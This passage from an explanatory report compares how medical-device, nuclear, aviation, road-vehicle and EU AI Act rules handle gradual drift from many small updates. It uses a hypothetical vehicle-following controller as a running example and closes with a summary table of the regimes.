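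The manufacturer could also publish a hash of each week's results immediately and keep the results private. If a dispute arises a year later, the reviewer can check the results against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them. A matching hash doesn't prove that the results are complete, so the manufacturer should publish the number of planned runs before testing starts.

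## What do existing regulations say about accumulated change?

Most regulators let manufacturers make small changes without a new review but require one for changes above some threshold. Whether slow drift reaches that threshold depends largely on which earlier version the manufacturer has to compare each new version with.

Manufacturers must obey statutes and regulations, but they can depart from a regulator's guidance, which is only a recommendation, if they meet the law in another way.

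### Medical devices and the last cleared version

Many US medical devices reach the market through a *510(k)*, a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The binding rule on later changes, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The rule applies to a device that is currently on sale and about to change, so a manufacturer might think it is enough to compare each new version with the one just before it.

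FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends an anchored comparison instead. The manufacturer compares each changed version with the "original device", normally the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). It can make many changes without a new 510(k), but it should submit one when their cumulative effect reaches the legal threshold. It documents changes that don't need a submission in its own records, which FDA investigators can ask to see.

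If the vehicle-following controller were a medical device, its manufacturer would compare version 25's gap of 1.50 seconds with the original 2.00 seconds rather than with the previous version's 1.52. At some point the manufacturer would have to conclude that the difference could significantly affect safety, but the guidance gives no numerical threshold. It lists response times and limits of operation among the specifications that may matter, but gives no method for measuring how much behavior has changed.

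If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k), even when routine tests produce no surprises. This would matter in the earlier hard-braking scenario, which the controller passed for 44 weeks while its remaining distance shrank. Significant improvements also need a new 510(k), so a manufacturer can't avoid review by arguing that a large change is for the better.

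The reference moves only when the FDA clears a new 510(k), so this is a form of re-baselining after review. The new submission should also describe relevant smaller changes made since the last clearance. It doesn't have to cover changes from before that clearance, so a manufacturer that received clearance for three successive losses of 0.32 seconds would not have to present the total of 0.96 seconds.

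### Approving changes before they happen

A manufacturer that retrains its software every week can't wait for FDA clearance each time. In December 2022, Congress created the *predetermined change control plan* as an alternative. Under section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, once the FDA has approved a plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without a new submission.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise require a submission to the FDA under the 2017 guidance. Smaller changes remain under that guidance. Agency staff stressed in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

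The FDA published guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The reissued guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

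The FDA's December 2024 text is unusually specific about which versions to compare. It says the manufacturer should test each newly modified device against both the original device and the last modified version, which combines an anchored comparison with an adjacent one. The manufacturer's impact assessment should cover each modification separately and then the cumulative impact of all of them. The text also applies to software that learns continuously. In the webinar, FDA staff suggested limiting what automatic updates may change.

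Some questions in the appendix concern problems that also affect a frozen scenario suite. For example, the manufacturer should consider how to keep developers from learning too much about test data they use repeatedly. It should also plan how to check that an improvement in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't come with an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity.

In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible cancers in live images. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make the software faster, provided that its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. If retraining speeds up processing by 20% and accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original baseline, the manufacturer can release the new version without a submission. Changing the dose of the imaging drug as well would require a submission, because the dose isn't in the plan.

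The manufacturer has to describe the cumulative impact before it makes any of the changes. This is feasible for two or three well-defined modifications, but for fifty rounds of retraining on future data, it can describe little more than the limits it intends to respect. Protection against drift therefore depends mostly on the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews. The guidance doesn't prescribe a distance measure or a maximum total change. A plan for the vehicle-following controller could state that the gap will stay within 0.30 seconds of version 0's gap. If the manufacturer proposed only a limit on driver overrides and the FDA accepted it, the gap could halve without violating the plan.

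A modification that fails its tests must not go into service if the failure is "unresolvable". Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance allows retesting after a resolvable failure, for instance when the cause is unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if the test computer was broken. But each retest gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck, so the manufacturer should record every attempt.

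The statute also limits drift from one product to the next. If a company uses a device with a plan as a predicate, it must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, so the predicate doesn't change with each update. However, according to the FDA's December 2024 text, a modified version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, so the predicate can still change over a series of reviews.

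RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a manufacturer that wants to update its plan may have to make a new submission, which must summarize the changes already made under the old plan. The FDA wants to know what the current device is like, but doesn't intend to reassess whether the old plan was adequate. The submission lets the agency see the accumulated change, though possibly years after the first update.

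Regulators from several countries have agreed on similar but weaker principles. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends continued monitoring of cumulative changes and of whether the evidence still supports the device's intended use. It suggests that manufacturers describe the cumulative impact of all planned changes "where possible". The document is not binding and doesn't specify how to measure that impact.

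### Nuclear power and "minimal" increases in risk

The US rule for changes to nuclear plants uses an adjacent comparison. Each plant has a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and analyzes possible accidents. Under 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a change only if it alters the technical specifications in the plant's license or meets any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. Another is creating the possibility of a new type of accident.

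These increases are measured against the safety report *as updated*, including changes made since the last formal update. When the NRC revised the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (1999) that operators should judge a change against the existing plant, "not the facility as originally described", so that they have complete and accurate information. This makes sense for a single decision, because an engineer replacing a pump needs to know which pipes are there now. But each minimal increase then becomes part of the starting point for the next one.

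The NRC also accepted industry guidance under which an increase doesn't count if it is too small or uncertain to establish. Suppose each of fifty changes makes an accident 3% more frequent, and engineers can estimate its frequency only to within 50%. They could not establish an increase from any single change, but together the changes would make the accident more than four times as frequent. Approval rules that pass every update unless a test proves harm have the same weakness.

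Fixed limits prevent some of this drift. Operators need approval before they exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and they must always meet the other regulatory limits. A change also isn't minimal if it moves an accident into a more frequent category, for example from "not expected during the life of the plant" to "expected once a year". These categories are broad, though, and the NRC noted that staying within one doesn't prove that an increase in frequency is minimal.

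The NRC settled on a numerical test for the consequences of accidents. An increase in the calculated radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the difference between the current dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose also stays within a stricter guideline value. Suppose the limit is 300 units and the current dose is 50. The first change may add up to 25 units, the second 22.5 and the third about 20. Under the 10% test alone, ten changes could raise the dose to 213. With a guideline value of 75, the first change could use up the whole allowance, so the fixed value is the main protection against drift.

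In a 1999 letter, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for a clear justification of the 10% figure and an explanation of how to keep frequent use of the test from eroding safety margins. But some members thought the guideline value already limited the cumulative increase enough, and some considered the concern about 10% overwrought.

Operators must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An inspector could use these records to work out the total change, but section 50.59 doesn't require anyone to calculate it. The newer Part 53 licensing rules, which CustomsMobile republishes, use a similar "minimal" test and compare changes against the same updated reference.

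Regulatory Guide 1.174, guidance for operators who use risk calculations to support a license change, does take account of cumulative risk. Its main measure is the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. An increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC normally considers an increase of up to ten in a million only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million, and it does not normally accept larger increases. Its reviewers also consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk.

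For example, a plant that starts at a risk of 20 in a million and makes fifty "very small" changes, each adding just under 1 in a million, reaches almost 70 in a million, about three and a half times its original risk. The guide provides a common unit for adding up such changes, which most rules on accumulated change lack. But the sum depends on a detailed model of how the plant can fail, and there is no equally established model for a learning controller.

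Commenters asked the NRC to also use the guide's numbers in section 50.59. The NRC declined because it had written the guide for changes its staff review, and because the guide includes severe accidents that the rule doesn't cover. In 2026 the agency issued a separate guide for plants whose licenses rely more on risk calculations. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the criteria in section 50.59 may not readily apply to those plants.

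### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer can develop a new model by amending an older model's *type certificate*, the regulator's approval of its design. Under the US changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, the new model must in principle meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may use older standards if the change isn't significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, or where the latest standards would add little safety or be impractical.

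When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must by law consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Under a similar rule for the vehicle-following controller, a change to a gap of 1.0 second would probably count as significant if the safety team had assumed 2.0 seconds.

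The FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, illustrates the principle with an aircraft's weight. If a manufacturer proposes a 5% increase after earlier increases of 10% and 15%, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 30%. It counts only increases since the manufacturer last brought the aircraft up to newer standards. Weight is easy to add up, but the rule doesn't provide an equivalent measure for the behavior of flight-control software.

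The 737 MAX shows that serious failures can happen even when the rule includes a cumulative requirement. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The new model had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

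*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reviews how the aircraft was certified. It was written by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel found that the certification process for changed products did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, which made the implications hard to recognize. The panel recommended evaluating how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and setting criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

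One change to MCAS itself closely resembles a change of policy in a controller. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the stabilizer in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

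Engineers made that increase in a single large step, so it was not a gradual drift caused by learning, and MCAS had other serious faults, including its reliance on one sensor at a time. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often small updates become dangerous, but stronger evidence that a legal duty to consider earlier changes isn't enough if reviewers lack a current description of what the controller does. In December 2020, Congress ordered the FAA to reconsider its approach to changed products.

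### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in countries that have adopted it and approve each type of vehicle before sale, including those of the European Union. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record the software configuration before and after each update, and use identification numbers to link the software to the approvals that depend on it.

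Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the update will affect an approved system. The manufacturer checks whether it adds or alters functions compared with those present at type approval, and whether the original test results still apply to the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority.

This comparison uses the approved vehicle as its baseline, so in principle it should catch gradual change. But the regulation doesn't explicitly require the manufacturer to add up the effects of successive updates, and it contains no general measure of driving behavior. An update that shortens the following gap by 0.02 seconds doesn't add a new function, so the important question would be at which version the original test results stop being valid. The manufacturer makes that assessment first.

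UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that take over driving within a lane on motorways, contains a more direct safeguard. Its original version sets minimum following distances, including a time gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. If the vehicle-following controller were such a system and kept the same time gap at that speed, version 20 would just comply and version 21 would not. Because the rule limits the behavior itself, it works regardless of how many updates a manufacturer makes or which version it uses as a reference. However, it would still allow the gap to shrink by a fifth, and it does not cover ordinary cruise control.

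The UN has also developed a broader regulation for automated driving systems, and a working party agreed on its text in January 2026. It relies on a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), audits of the developer's safety management, and reports on performance in service. This approach suits systems too varied for one list of numerical limits, but it leaves more of the choice of measures to the developer.

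In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve each type before sale. It can still investigate defects and require recalls. If no standard covers the gap a controller keeps behind the vehicle ahead, neither the original 2.0 seconds nor the later 1.0 second needs federal approval.

### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

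The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

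Article 43(4) makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay in compliance as it changes. The arrangement closely resembles the FDA's change control plans, but it is part of the binding law, and for many types of system the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

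The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't say that providers must add up successive ones. Fifty unplanned updates might each leave the system in compliance and not trigger a new assessment. Compliance is an absolute standard, though, so an update that takes the system below a requirement counts even if the update is tiny. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives reviewers a fixed number for comparison. But as with driver overrides, accuracy could stay level while behavior changes.

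The Act contains no general measure of behavioral change. It requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the rules for substantial modification, and those guidelines could supply one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

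Most of these duties would not apply directly to the vehicle-following controller, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws. The EU must take the AI requirements into account when it adds rules under those laws.

### Is a cumulative assessment worth the burden?

Regulators often justify looser rules for small changes by pointing to the work that strict rules create. Before 1999, a nuclear operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, however slightly. The NRC concluded that a strict reading of this rule placed a significant burden on the industry without a clear safety benefit. It also reasoned that its safety analyses were cautious enough to absorb minimal increases. During the consultation, two commenters worried that they would have to search all past evaluations for the most cautious baseline, and the NRC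 said they would not.

US law also requires the FDA to request only the information it needs and to consider the least burdensome way for a manufacturer to show substantial equivalence. Change control plans are partly meant to reduce the number of submissions. Baumhardt, who advises device companies, regrets that a manufacturer can't establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a streamlined route for changes to its own device. The FDA accepts that route only for modifying an existing plan.

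The IMDRF expects plans to add work at the start but save work over a product's lifetime. Manufacturers have to plan changes, analyze risks and prepare documents earlier, which may raise costs and delay the first release. Regulators have to review more complex submissions, in some countries by the same deadline as submissions without a plan. The IMDRF suggests limiting the number of changes in each plan, and adding the plan to a later submission if it would otherwise delay the launch.

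These are good arguments against fully reviewing every update, but weaker ones against measuring every update from a fixed reference. A nuclear operator can't rebuild the plant as it was in 1975 to test it beside the current one, but a controller's manufacturer can keep version 0 and rerun it with little effort. People then need to examine only the updates whose total change from version 0 exceeds a limit.

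The FDA's 2017 guidance, its guidance on change control plans, the IMDRF's principles and the aviation rule all call for a cumulative assessment but don't specify a behavioral measure. UN Regulation 157 includes a behavioral measure, following distance, but doesn't require anyone to track how much that distance has shrunk from the original. The table compares the main regimes, with binding rules marked "law" and recommendations marked "guidance".

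| Regime | Reference for comparison | Trigger for a new review | Are small changes added up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices without a plan | Last cleared version (guidance) | Possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness (law) | Yes, with no set measure (guidance) |
| US medical devices with a plan | Original and last modified versions (guidance) | Significant change outside the plan (law) | Yes, with measures the manufacturer proposes (guidance) |
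| US nuclear plants, section 50.59 | Plant as it stands now (law) | More than a minimal increase in risk, or another listed criterion (law) | Not required, though fixed limits apply |
| US nuclear plants, Guide 1.174 | Current risk and total risk (guidance) | None of its own, since the NRC is already reviewing the change | Yes, mainly as core damage frequency (guidance) |
| US aircraft | Certified design and earlier relevant changes (law) | Significant change, which brings in newer standards (law) | Yes, with no behavioral measure (law) |
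| Road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle as approved (law where adopted) | Effect on the type approval (law where adopted) | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Initial conformity assessment (law) | Substantial modification (law) | Not explicitly |
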